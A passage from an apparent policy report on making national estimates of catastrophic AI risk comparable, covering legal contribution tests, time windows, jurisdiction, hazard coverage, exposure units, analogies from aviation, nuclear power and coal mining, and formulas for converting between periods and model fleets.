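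Some harms are ongoing and have no distinct event to count. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a "standing condition" and suggest watching for abnormal changes in its rate, as banks do with fraud losses. A national estimate should report such harm as a separate rate, because estimators who counted all the deaths in a period as one event could pass any threshold by choosing a long enough period.

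### How much the model must have contributed

Another of the ten test cases was an alleged plot, disrupted by Indian authorities, to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so Gomez and colleagues recorded no need for an international response. Someone estimating future attacks has to decide in advance how much a model must help for an attack to count toward the event.

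SB 53 uses a material contribution test instead of the but-for test. A developer's work on a model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but the law does not define that phrase. The loosest rule would count every event in which someone used AI. The table applies these tests to four imaginary chemical attacks. Its entries for material contribution reflect one plausible reading of the phrase.

| What the model did | But for the model | Material contribution | Any involvement |
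|---|---|---|---|
| Taught a novice a step that he could not have learned elsewhere | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Taught a step that a second model also taught him | Does not count for either model | Counts for both | Counts for both |
| Repeated a textbook that he would otherwise have used | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| Translated his hotel booking | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |

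The attacker who consulted two models is the hardest case for national estimates. Each developer could truthfully report that the attack would have happened without its model, so a government that added up their reports would find no risk from AI, even though there would have been no attack without it. A government can avoid this error by applying the but-for test to all frontier models together.

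The first RAISE Act had a stricter test for cases in which a person used the model to do harm. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or mitigate the harm. Gluck notes that New York removed this language when it amended the act. The change helps estimators because very few users of a model will attempt mass murder, so a test of probable consequences could exclude much of the misuse that worries governments. Whether a developer could have prevented an attack matters for deciding blame, but an estimate of harm also needs to include deaths from attacks that the developer could not have prevented.

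California's SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This could exclude many harms. If a model explains a published method for making a toxin, for example, the harm might not count even if the attacker would never have found the method alone. SB 1047 had a stricter condition, excluding such information only if an ordinary person could reasonably get it elsewhere. Neither exclusion would obviously cover a model that diagnoses why an attacker's experiments failed, since no published source contains that advice.

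SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A US estimate that followed it would omit a lawful but mistaken strike by an autonomous American weapon that killed 60 civilians, while an estimate from a country without this exclusion might count it. Gomez and colleagues propose no military exclusion, but they defer to existing ones, so they discarded a case about reported Israeli use of AI to select targets. SB 53's remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute, but it changes little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

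A failure to prevent harm usually meets none of these tests. Gomez and colleagues excluded a case in which OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The AI did not help to cause the deaths, although it might have helped to detect the danger.

Indirect deaths are harder to sort, and Koessler and colleagues concede that the line between direct and indirect harm can be blurry. Suppose AI-assisted hackers cut the power to a city. Five people die in an explosion at a substation, 40 when hospital equipment fails, and 10 in crashes at unlit junctions. Over the next two years, bankruptcies caused by the blackout lead to several suicides. The attack passes a threshold of 50 only if the road deaths count. A reasonable rule would count everyone who died during the blackout and would have lived if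 the power had stayed on. It would leave out the suicides, because it is very hard to separate them from those that would have happened anyway.

### Harm that comes years after release

SB 53 sets no limit on how long after a model's release a harm can occur and still count. The 12-month limit that Koessler and colleagues suggest would greatly change some estimates. Suppose a new model adds one percentage point to the chance that a terrorist group eventually carries out a biological attack. The group needs time to recruit people, buy equipment and fail a few times, so only 0.05 points fall in the first year after release, 0.25 in the second, 0.4 in the third and 0.3 later. An estimate with a 12-month window would include only a twentieth of the added risk. For phishing or ransomware, which criminals can carry out with a new model within days, the same window might include nearly all of it.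 Two states with the same 12-month rule could therefore both underestimate biological risk relative to cyber risk and spend too little on vaccines.

With a long window, investigators may struggle to find out which model provided the crucial help, since attackers may have used a dozen after five years. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have made this somewhat easier, because both required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as a model was available, plus five years. Short periods are also easier to assess, as Koessler and colleagues point out. A state can get most of the benefits of both long and short windows by using a window of perhaps ten years and publishing how much of the risk falls in each year, so that others can cut the estimate to a shorter period.

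The window for counting a model's harms should open when training ends and should not close when the developer withdraws the model. SB 53 covers a model's development, storage and internal use as well as its deployment. If thieves copy a model's weights six months before release and use them in an attack, a window that opens on release day would exclude the attack. Withdrawing a model may not end the danger, because a group that already has the model's instructions can carry on without it. The recommended window applies to harm from one model, whereas the time horizon of a national estimate may cover many.

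### Which country the harm belongs to

Suppose an American company develops a model and runs it in an Irish data centre, and an attacker in Brazil uses it to kill 80 people there. The deaths belong in America's source-based figure and Brazil's impact-based one. The table shows how many of the 80 deaths each country would include under different combinations of rules.

| Rules in use | United States | Ireland | Brazil | Sum |
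|---|---|---|---|---|
| All source-based, by the developer's country | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| All impact-based | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| United States source-based, the others impact-based | 80 | 0 | 80 | 160 |
| United States impact-based, the others source-based | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All count any model developed, deployed or operating on their territory | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |

A country with many AI companies and good defences would look safest with an impact-based estimate, while a country with no AI companies would look safest with a source-based one. If every government chose the method that gave it the lower number, which is quite plausible, much of the world's risk would be missing from all the national estimates.

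The rule that produces 240 comes from New York, where the RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. This is a sensible way to decide which companies a state can regulate, but it would fail as a counting rule because a popular model is available almost everywhere, so nearly every country would count the same deaths. SB 53 has no such limit, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not require the victims to be in California.

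A law can also mix the two methods. SB 1047 took a source-based approach by regulating the developers of models, but it defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect in the state. If a Californian model had helped someone shut down Brazil's power grid, the clause on cyberattacks might not have applied. An estimate using that clause would not measure either the risk California creates or the risk it bears.

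Source-based estimates also need a rule for modified models. If a Canadian company retrains an American model and someone then misuses the result, either country could be the source. Under SB 1047, a copy retrained with less than 3 × 10^25 operations would have remained a derivative of the original, while anyone who used at least that many, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. These numbers will soon be outdated as training becomes more efficient, but countries could agree on the principle and revise the figures.

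Even if every country uses impact-based estimates, adding up their event counts can count the same event more than once. If the hospital campaign counts as one incident with 60 deaths worldwide, each of the six affected countries will list it, and the sum will show six catastrophes. Their domestic deaths will still add up to 60. A world total of events requires a shared list in which each event appears once.

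### Which routes to catastrophe the estimate covers

Suppose one state reports a 0.2% annual chance of a catastrophe from biological misuse, and another reports 0.6% for biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control combined. If biological misuse accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of the second figure, the first state has twice the biological risk, even though its reported figure is a third as large. The first state's total risk might also be higher, but comparing totals would require its estimates for cyberattacks and loss of control.

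US rules for rocket launches show how much the grouping of hazards matters. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) gives the old limits as 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of debris, toxic release and blast, and the combined limit as 100 per million launches. Because these are expected numbers of casualties, a launch at the combined limit could have a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty or a 1 in a million chance of a hundred.

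Although the total allowed barely changed, the new rule treats some launches differently. A rocket with 40 expected casualties per million launches from debris and none from the other hazards would have broken the old rule but satisfies the new one. A rocket at 30 for each hazard satisfies both, although its total risk is more than twice as high. Similarly, a state that kept its cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks below separate limits could still have a higher total risk than a state that exceeded one of those limits.

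The combined limit also leaves out some hazards, despite its name. ACTA, a company that commented on the proposal, objected that it excluded spacecraft that fail in orbit and later fall back uncontrolled. The FAA confirmed this and explained that the law allowed it to license only deliberate re-entries. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, as in force in August 2026, keep the combined limit for the same three hazards and let the FAA judge any others case by case. An AI estimate that claims to cover "all" risk needs a similar list of the hazards it covers, so that readers know whether it includes, for example, an accidental failure of an AI system that runs a power grid.

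ACTA also objected that the FAA wrote the new limit to one significant figure, so a launch at 149 in a million rounds down to 100 in a million and passes. The FAA replied that its estimates were too uncertain for the difference to mean anything. For a new rocket with two successful flights, the FAA's standard method gave a 28% chance of failure, with about a one in five chance that the true figure was at least twice that. AI estimators have much less evidence than rocket engineers, so a state that reports a total of 0.63% is almost certainly claiming more precision than it has.

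Lists of AI risks differ in which harms they include. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers assess biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. It leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 covers. The framework also proposes assessing each category separately. Adding the four estimates together would count some deaths twice, because automated research would lead to deaths mainly through the other categories. The EU's code of practice includes large-scale manipulation, which has no equivalent in SB 53.

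Under SB 53, the hospital campaign might not qualify even if its 60 deaths were counted as a single incident. If the hackers chose the targets and directed each step, the attacks would not meet the law's condition that the model act without meaningful human oversight, and the model would not have evaded anyone's control. SB 1047 also covered models that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack. Human hackers with AI assistance are among the most likely causes of a serious attack in the near term, so an estimate that followed SB 53 exactly would omit an important part of the cyber risk.

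### Total risk or the increase due to AI

States must also specify whether an estimate covers the total risk or only the part that AI adds. If one state reports a 0.5% annual chance of a biological attack and another reports that AI adds 0.1 percentage points, their situations may be identical, because the first may have faced a 0.4% chance without AI.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) separates AI's effect from the baseline risk by first estimating the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then asking experts how much AI changes each part of the estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports AI's effect as a ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it. A ratio of two is hard to use unless the baseline is published with it, since it could mean a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 1% to 2%.

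Ziosi and colleagues found that developers already use different baselines, so states should agree on one, such as the risk with no AI use. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes systems competitors are expected to release, each company could justify a reckless release by predicting that its rivals will be reckless. Governments could reason the same way about one another. The choice of baseline hardly matters for loss of control, since the risk without AI is zero.

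## Choosing the unit: per model, per deployment, per year or cumulative

Two states can define catastrophe identically and still publish figures that differ by a factor of a million if they choose different exposure units. Suppose a country always has 20 frontier models in use. Each model stays in use for two years, so companies release ten new ones a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe during that time. Businesses install each model in 5,000 products. If none of this changes, the country should expect an average of one catastrophe a century, and officials could report that risk in four ways.

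| Unit | Figure | Question it answers | Who needs it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per model | 0.1% over the model's life | Should a company release this model? | Developers and regulators | Leaves out how many models there are |
| Per deployment | 1 in 5 million | Should a hospital or bank install it? | Businesses that use AI, and their insurers | Can fall while the total risk grows |
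| Per year | 1% | How much should the state prepare? | Emergency planners | Means little without a stated model fleet |
| Cumulative | 26% over 30 years | Will it happen at all by a given date? | Legislators and treaty negotiators | Depends on the end date |

### Per model

A per-model figure suits a release decision. Koessler and colleagues think the risks of frontier AI could come largely from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model. In one example, a company that deploys a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by following its instructions. A regulator can compare that increase with a limit, and the company can lower the risk by adding safeguards.

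A limit on each model's risk does not limit total risk. If releases rise from ten to thirty a year and each model's risk stays at 0.1%, the expected number of catastrophes could triple. The increase might be smaller for deliberate attacks. Attackers may need only one model and would presumably pick the one with the weakest safeguards, so twenty more well-protected models might add very little risk. Multiplying by the number of models makes more sense for accidents, since each system can fail without the others.

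Companies could also get around a per-model limit by splitting their products. If the limit were 0.1%, a developer whose general model had an estimated risk of 0.12% could instead release a chemistry model and a coding model at 0.06% each, and both would fall below the limit.

Calculating a total from per-model figures requires knowing how many models there are, which is hard to establish. Suppose a company completes one training run and sells the result in two sizes. Over a year, it releases four dated versions of each size. It keeps a more capable version for its own researchers and fine-tunes 40 copies for business customers by training them further on a small set of examples. It also publishes the weights of the smaller size, and outsiders make 2,000 modified copies.

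| What counts as a model | Number of models |
|---|---|
| A training run | 1 |
| A product name | 2 |
| A dated version | 8 |
| The same, plus the internal version | 9 |
| The same, plus customers' fine-tuned copies | 49 |
| The same, plus outsiders' modified copies | 2,049 |

At 0.1% per model, this one training run would carry a 0.1% risk by the first count and about two expected catastrophes by the last, which is absurd because most of the copies add almost no risk. A few might add a lot, because outsiders can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, and this takes so little computing power that a compute test like the one in SB 1047 would treat the result as the same model. The count should also include the internal version, since a loss of control could begin inside the company before it released anything.

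Open weights are a further problem because developers cannot withdraw them. If two of the ten models released each year have open weights and people never stop using them, 36 models will be in use in the country after ten years instead of 20. Old models may pose less risk as better ones appear and defenders fix the weaknesses that the old ones could exploit, or they may become more dangerous as people find ways to make them more capable. Estimators have to state which of these assumptions their figure uses.

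The best rule is probably to count model families. Everything descended from one training run would count once, and the family's figure would include the risk from its most dangerous copy. The company in the example would then have one model, and the count would no longer rise whenever somebody uploaded another copy. However, the figure would be harder to estimate, because developers do not know what outsiders have done with published weights. Families can also be hard to separate when one company trains its model on another's outputs.

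### Per deployment

"Deployment" can mean at least three things. Koessler and colleagues use it for a company's decision to put a model into service, which happens roughly once per model. A hospital might use it for installing the model in its own software, and an engineer might use it for a single conversation or task. Suppose one model from the opening example, with its 0.1% risk over two years, is installed 5,000 times and used ten billion times in that period. The risk per deployment is 1 in 1,000 if deployment means release, 1 in 5 million if it means installation, and 1 in 10 trillion if it means a single use. Estimators should therefore write "per release", "per installation" or "per use".

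Businesses mostly need the risk per deployment. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its context, its prompts, the tools it can reach and the other software around it. A model that drafts letters for a dentist poses much less danger than the same model with access to the valves at a waterworks. The waterworks and its insurer need a figure for that deployment, and an average over 5,000 products would be little help to them.

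The average risk per use can also fall while the total risk grows. If better safeguards halve the risk per use while the number of uses grows tenfold, the country should expect five times as many catastrophes. The average can even fall without any improvement in safety. Suppose a phone company adds the model to its keyboard and a billion people start using it to correct their spelling. The risk per use drops sharply, but the danger at the waterworks stays the same.

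A per-installation figure also leaves out whether installations fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers at once, including machines in airports and hospitals. The UK Government drew on that outage when it added "digital resilience failure" to its 2026 risk register. If 5,000 organisations depend on the same AI model, one bad update could affect all of them at once. Separate failures spread over several years could produce the same risk per installation, but emergency services would find them much easier to handle.

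### Per year

An annual figure covers all the models that could cause a catastrophe in a given year, so it reflects both how dangerous each model is and how many there are. It suits national planning because governments budget by the year and have to weigh AI against floods and pandemics.

The estimator has to state the model fleet, meaning all the frontier models in use in the place and period the estimate covers. Suppose States E and F each have 20 models in use and report a risk of 1% a year. E's figure is for its current fleet, while F's is an average for the next decade, in which F expects its fleet to grow steadily to 100. If risk is proportional to the number of models, F's risk today is only about 0.33% a year. E's figure will soon be too low if its fleet grows.

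A useful description of the fleet would give a date, the number of model families, how many have open weights, how many are used only internally, how much people use them, and what safeguards the estimate assumes. In an impact-based estimate, a country with no AI companies may have almost as large a fleet as the United States, because its residents and the people who might attack it can use American and Chinese models.

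Because harm can come years after a model's release, it also matters whether an annual figure counts harm by year of release or year of death. Hospitals need the count by year of death, but that count can make the current risk look reassuringly low. If releases double every year and harm typically comes three years after release, this year's harm comes from a group of models only an eighth as large as this year's releases. A government that looked only at this year's deaths would miss most of the risk that companies had already created.

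### Cumulative

For irreversible harms, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, whether the event ever happens matters more than when, so a cumulative probability is the natural unit. It also helps people see the importance of small annual risks, since a 0.1% chance each year amounts to almost 10% over a century.

A cumulative risk figure depends heavily on its end date. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 1% over ten years, 3% over 30 years and 63% over a thousand years. Any constant annual risk approaches certainty over a long enough period, so a cumulative figure with no end date could correspond to almost any annual risk. If the end date is fixed, the period covered shrinks as the date approaches. An estimate of the risk "by 2050" covers 24 years if made in 2026 and ten if made in 2040. At 0.1% a year, it would fall from about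 2.4% to 1%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that AI had become safer.

The risk from AI is unlikely to stay constant. If most of the danger comes in a few years when people are still learning to control very capable systems, the cumulative probability will rise quickly in those years and then level off. A 30-year estimate and a 100-year estimate might then be nearly the same. Neither would show whether the dangerous years were the next three or the 2040s, which a government would want to know.

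Cumulative probabilities work badly for events that can happen repeatedly. A state that expects five attacks over 30 years has a 99.3% chance of at least one, and a state that expects 50 has a chance of almost exactly 100%. The two percentages are nearly the same, although the second state expects ten times as many attacks.

### How aviation and nuclear power chose their units

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour came from accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of these accidents were caused by failures in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do at least as well, which meant no more than one such accident per ten million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure and divided the allowance equally among them. The limit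 of one in a billion therefore applies to each kind of failure, and reading it as the limit for all system failures together would understate the total allowance by a factor of 100.

Flight hours are a suitable unit for aircraft risk because some aircraft fly far more than others, and a limit per year would make an unused aircraft look very safe. But many accidents happen during take-off or landing, and every flight has one of each, whether it lasts one hour or twelve. Accident statisticians therefore often count accidents per flight, so the industry uses both units.

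Nuclear regulators measure risk per reactor-year. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that US operators must keep the risk per reactor-year below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and below 1 in a million for a large radioactive release. The French limit for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American limit for core damage. A year is a sensible unit for a machine that runs most of the time and exposes the same neighbours throughout. Countries also know how many reactors they have, so they can easily work out a national figure. A hundred reactors that only just met the American limit would average about one core-damage accident a century.

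However, reactors can fail together. In 2011, the same earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima plant. A limit per plant, such as the UK's limit on the risk of death to a member of the public, can cover all the reactors on a site, whereas a limit per reactor allows more risk at sites with more reactors.

Both industries chose a unit that operators already record and that carries roughly similar danger each time. AI has no such unit, because an hour with a model might be spent on a recipe or a cyberattack, and nobody logs the hours that people use downloaded models. The nearest equivalent to a reactor-year would be a year of use of one model family, but danger would vary much more between model families than between reactors.

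### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

Changing the denominator can reverse a trend. In their 1982 book *Risk/Benefit Analysis*, Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson showed that between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mining fell per ton of coal but rose per worker.

Official statistics show the same reversal. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* lists the number of miners and deaths for each year, and provides the 1950 figures in this table. *Injury Experience In Coal Mining, 1970* (Moyer, 1973) provides the workforce and output for 1970.

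| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | Down 60% |
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 | Down 70% |
| Coal output, million tons | About 560 | 609.8 | Up 9% |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.43 | Down 63% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | Up 35% |

The two rates moved in opposite directions because output per miner rose from about 1,160 tons a year to about 4,220. Fewer miners died per ton, but each miner produced 3.6 times as many tons, so deaths per miner rose. Both rates are correct. A government deciding how to supply its power stations would want to know deaths per ton, and someone deciding whether to work in a mine would want to know deaths per miner.

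The rise per miner is less certain than the fall per ton because it depends on the starting year. In 1951, when an explosion in Illinois killed 119 men, the rate was 1.78 per thousand, almost the same as in 1970. It fell to 1.31 by 1953 and was back up to 1.71 in 1960. Moyer's figures also imply that the average miner worked about 1,800 hours in 1970, and if miners worked fewer hours in 1950, part of the increase came from longer exposure. Henderson (1977) compared predicted and actual death rates for the early 1970s both per man-hour and per ton. By 2025 the rate had fallen to 0.13 per thousand, with 8 deaths among 62,246 miners.

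AI companies could truthfully report a falling risk per conversation while the risk to each citizen rose, if the number of conversations grew faster than the risk of each one fell.

### Mixed units in the UK's risk register

The UK's National Risk Register combines several units in one document. The current edition, published on 14 July 2026, contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes, and score that scenario's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5.

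The bands here come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), where two pairs of casualty bands overlap slightly. The short guide to the 2026 edition names the five impact levels but does not give the number of deaths or the cost for each.

| Impact level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2. Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
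| 3. Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4. Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

An event that only just met California's definition of an AI catastrophe would rank low on this scale. Fifty-one deaths would be "moderate", and 51 serious injuries with no deaths would be "limited". A loss of $1 billion, which is somewhat less than £1 billion, would also be "moderate".

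The bands cover only some of the seven kinds of impact that officials score: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. In the 2025 edition, officials scored each from 0 to 5, looking mainly at effects within the UK, and combined these into one overall score. In 2026 they raised water supply failure to level 5 because further analysis had shown much larger effects on essential services. A risk can therefore be rated catastrophic without causing more than 1,000 deaths, so estimators should not treat the rating as a threshold for deaths.

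The likelihood scale also has five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. These are chances over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious acts, because the government thinks such threats can change much more quickly. Officials estimate the likelihood of an attack by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

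Both kinds of risk appear on the same chart. If a cyberattack on the water supply and an accidental failure each had a 4% likelihood, both would score 3. But the attack would be about two and a half times as likely in any one year, because its 4% covers two years and the accident's covers five. The 2025 edition describes the two sets of likelihoods as comparable, but they cover different periods even though they use the same scoring bands.

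If officials added AI scenarios to the chart, an AI-assisted attack would get the two-year window and an accidental failure of an AI controller would get the five-year one. They could reasonably put loss of control in either window, because a system that undermined its operators' control might have no human attacker behind it but could behave much like one.

AI itself currently has neither window, because the government classes it as a chronic risk. The government removed chronic risks from the register after the 2020 edition and assesses them separately. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 of them in seven themes, with AI under technology and cyber security. It uses futures and systems thinking to explore how a risk might develop and affect other areas of policy. The 2026 guide also requires the officials responsible for each acute risk to provide evidence, at every update,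 of how chronic risks such as AI make it worse. This evidence could be a good source for a national estimate if the government published the size of the effect. For cyberattacks, the guide states only that AI can make them faster, more efficient and easier to launch.

Scoring attacks over two years and accidents over five always makes attacks look less frequent relative to accidents. This bias matters even though the estimates are very uncertain, because that uncertainty can push a score either up or down. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government puts the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. The government could correct the bias by publishing an annual rate beside each score.

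### An annual national figure, with per-model figures beside it

An annual national figure is the best unit for comparing states. Officials can compare it with the risk of a pandemic, and it allows a fair comparison between a country with five models in use and one with fifty. Unlike a cumulative probability, it does not depend on an end date, and if it is expressed as an expected number of events, it keeps rising as attacks become more frequent. Estimators can also calculate it from the other units if they know which models are in use and what period the estimates cover.

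AI may change too quickly for a single annual rate to stay accurate, which is a good reason to publish a separate rate for each of the next several years, with the fleet assumed for each. For irreversible harm, a state should add a cumulative figure with a specified end date, since an annual rate gives people a poor sense of a danger that builds up over decades.

A more serious objection is that nobody makes decisions about the national total. Companies and regulators decide about particular models, so they still need per-model figures. Governments need them too, to understand why the total has changed. Suppose the annual risk rises from 1% to 1.5% while the number of releases rises from ten a year to thirty. The average risk per model has halved, from 0.1% to 0.05%. A minister who saw only the annual figure might blame companies for weak safeguards, when the risk rose because there were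 more models. If they saw only the per-model figure, they might think the problem was shrinking.

The per-model figures will often not add up to the national figure. Ten companies might each report a 0.1% risk from the same terrorist group. The group needs only one of their models, so the sum would overstate the risk. If the companies applied the but-for test, the sum could be zero, as with the attacker who consulted two models. A government should therefore estimate the national figure directly and explain any gap between it and the sum of the per-model figures.

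Publishing the biological risk from each model by name would also show attackers which one to use. The UK register deals with a similar problem by grouping its most sensitive risks and publishing an average score for each group. A regulator could do the same with models but should also publish the highest figure in each group, because one badly protected model could account for nearly all of the group's risk.

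## Converting estimates to the same threshold and unit

Estimators rarely choose the same definitions, so anyone comparing their figures usually has to convert them first. Changing the time period takes one formula. Converting an estimate for a single model to one for a whole fleet is harder, because it depends on whether the models are likely to fail together. Converting between death thresholds requires a guess at how much rarer large disasters are than small ones.

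Converting a percentage requires knowing what event it describes. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain. That could mean it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. AI risk estimates have the same ambiguity. The chance that one interaction with a system causes harm is usually tiny, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year can be high. If each interaction has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm and there are a billion interactions a year, the annual chance is about 63%.

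### From any period to an annual rate

The annual rate, r, is the expected number of catastrophic events per year, so over T years a country should expect rT of them. Seismologists use the same quantity for earthquakes. As *Earthquake Hazards 101* explains, if events follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random with a constant average rate, the chance of none in a period with an expected number n is e^(−n), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one event in T years is therefore:

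P = 1 − e^(−rT)

Rearranging this gives the annual rate behind a published probability:

r = −ln(1 − P) / T

*Different Probability Maps* applies the first formula to a place where a flood has a 1 in 100 chance each year. The expected number of floods over 50 years is 0.5, but the chance of at least one is 39% rather than 50%, because some 50-year periods have two or more.

The table uses the second formula. A rate of 1% means 0.01 expected events a year.

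| Published figure | Annual rate | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in one year | 1.0% | 100 years |
| 1% over five years | 0.20% | 500 years |
| 1% over 30 years | 0.034% | 3,000 years |
| 26% over 30 years | 1.0% | 100 years |

The three 1% figures differ by up to thirty times, while 1% a year and 26% over 30 years describe the same risk.

Dividing a probability by the number of years gives almost the same answer as the formula when the probability is small, but gives too low a rate when it is large. A 90% chance over 30 years is a rate of 7.7% a year, but dividing gives only 3%. Even with the formula, small differences between very high probabilities change the rate a lot. Raising a 30-year probability from 99% to 99.9% increases the rate by half, from 15% to 23% a year.

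The UK's risk register gives likelihoods over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for malicious acts. This table converts both to the chance in a single year.

| Score | Published likelihood | Accidents and natural hazards, per year | Malicious acts, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
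| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |

The UK Government puts a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen in the 5–25% band (a likelihood score of 4) over five years, which is equivalent to one every 17 to 97 years on average. It assesses attacks over two years, so an attack in the same band could be up to 14 times as frequent. An attack that scores 3 can be more likely in any given year than an accident that scores 4. A band should stay a range after conversion, because using the midpoint of 5–25% would give 3.2% a year for a pandemic and hide a more than fivefold difference between the lowest and highest annual rates.

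### From one model to a fleet

To convert a risk per model, per car or per flight-hour into a national risk, an estimator needs to know how many models, cars or flight-hours there are. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter for engineering students, describes a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. If the Netherlands had 1,000 such cars, they would cause an average of one death a century. If it had 10 million, each with the same risk, they would cause an average of 100 deaths a year.

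Converting a rate per hour of use into a rate per year also requires knowing the hours of use per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* restates aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours as one per 114,155 aircraft-years, which assumes that an aircraft flies all 8,760 hours of the year. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the same limit is one per 333,000 aircraft-years or so.

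For AI models, let each of 12 models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe during the year. If the models are independent, so that what happens with one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.99^12, or 88.6%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remaining 11.4%. In general, for n independent models that each have a probability p:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

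If the risks are not independent, the total can be anywhere from 1% to 12%. It is 1% if a single cause accounts for all 12 figures, for example one terrorist group that has a 1% chance of attacking and could use any of the models. It is 12% if no two models can cause a catastrophe in the same year, for example if the group has a 12% chance of a successful attack and picks one of the 12 models at random.

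The real figure is probably in between. In this table, a "shared cause" is one that makes all 12 models cause a catastrophe if it happens. Each model's total risk is always 1%.

| How the models' risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All of each model's risk comes from a shared cause | 1.0% |
| 90% comes from a shared cause | 2.1% |
| Half comes from a shared cause | 6.3% |
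| The models are independent | 11.4% |
| Only one model can cause a catastrophe in a given year | 12.0% |

Frontier models could fail together for several reasons. Companies train them with similar methods on similar data, so a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may well work on others. Some developers train models on the outputs of a competitor's model, which can pass on that model's weaknesses. The same criminals and terrorists can also try every model on the market.

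There is little direct evidence on how strongly frontier models depend on one another, and the closest comes from ordinary cybersecurity. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reviews research that found cyber losses to be "tail-dependent", meaning that very large losses tend to happen together. This is some reason to expect the same of losses from AI-assisted hacking, but it doesn't provide a number for the formula.

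An expert's uncertainty can also make the risks from different models dependent. An expert might say 1% per model because they see a 10% chance that current safeguards are badly flawed, in which case every model has a 10% risk, and a 90% chance that the safeguards work and the risk is close to zero. The chance of at least one catastrophe from 12 models is then 7.2%, even if the models fail independently given the quality of the safeguards. If the expert gives 1% a year for the same reason, the chance over 30 years is 9.6%, compared with 26% for a known, constant rate of 1% a year.

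Dependence can make catastrophes larger but less frequent. If a shared flaw caused 12 disasters at once, once a century on average, the expected number would still be 0.12 a year, the same as if one disaster happened about every eight years. Under a rule that counts harms from the same fault as one event, the expected number would fall to 0.01 a year.

Within a single attack, dependence between the steps usually raises the risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried to put companies' safety thresholds on a common scale by multiplying the chances that an attacker completes each step (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). For biological attacks, they note that a team skilled enough to enhance a pathogen is also more likely to manage the next step, stabilising it for use as a weapon. If half of all teams complete each of two steps 80% of the time and the other half always fail, the average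 success rate is 40% per step. Multiplying the averages gives 16%, but the true chance of completing both steps is 32%.

### From one death threshold to another

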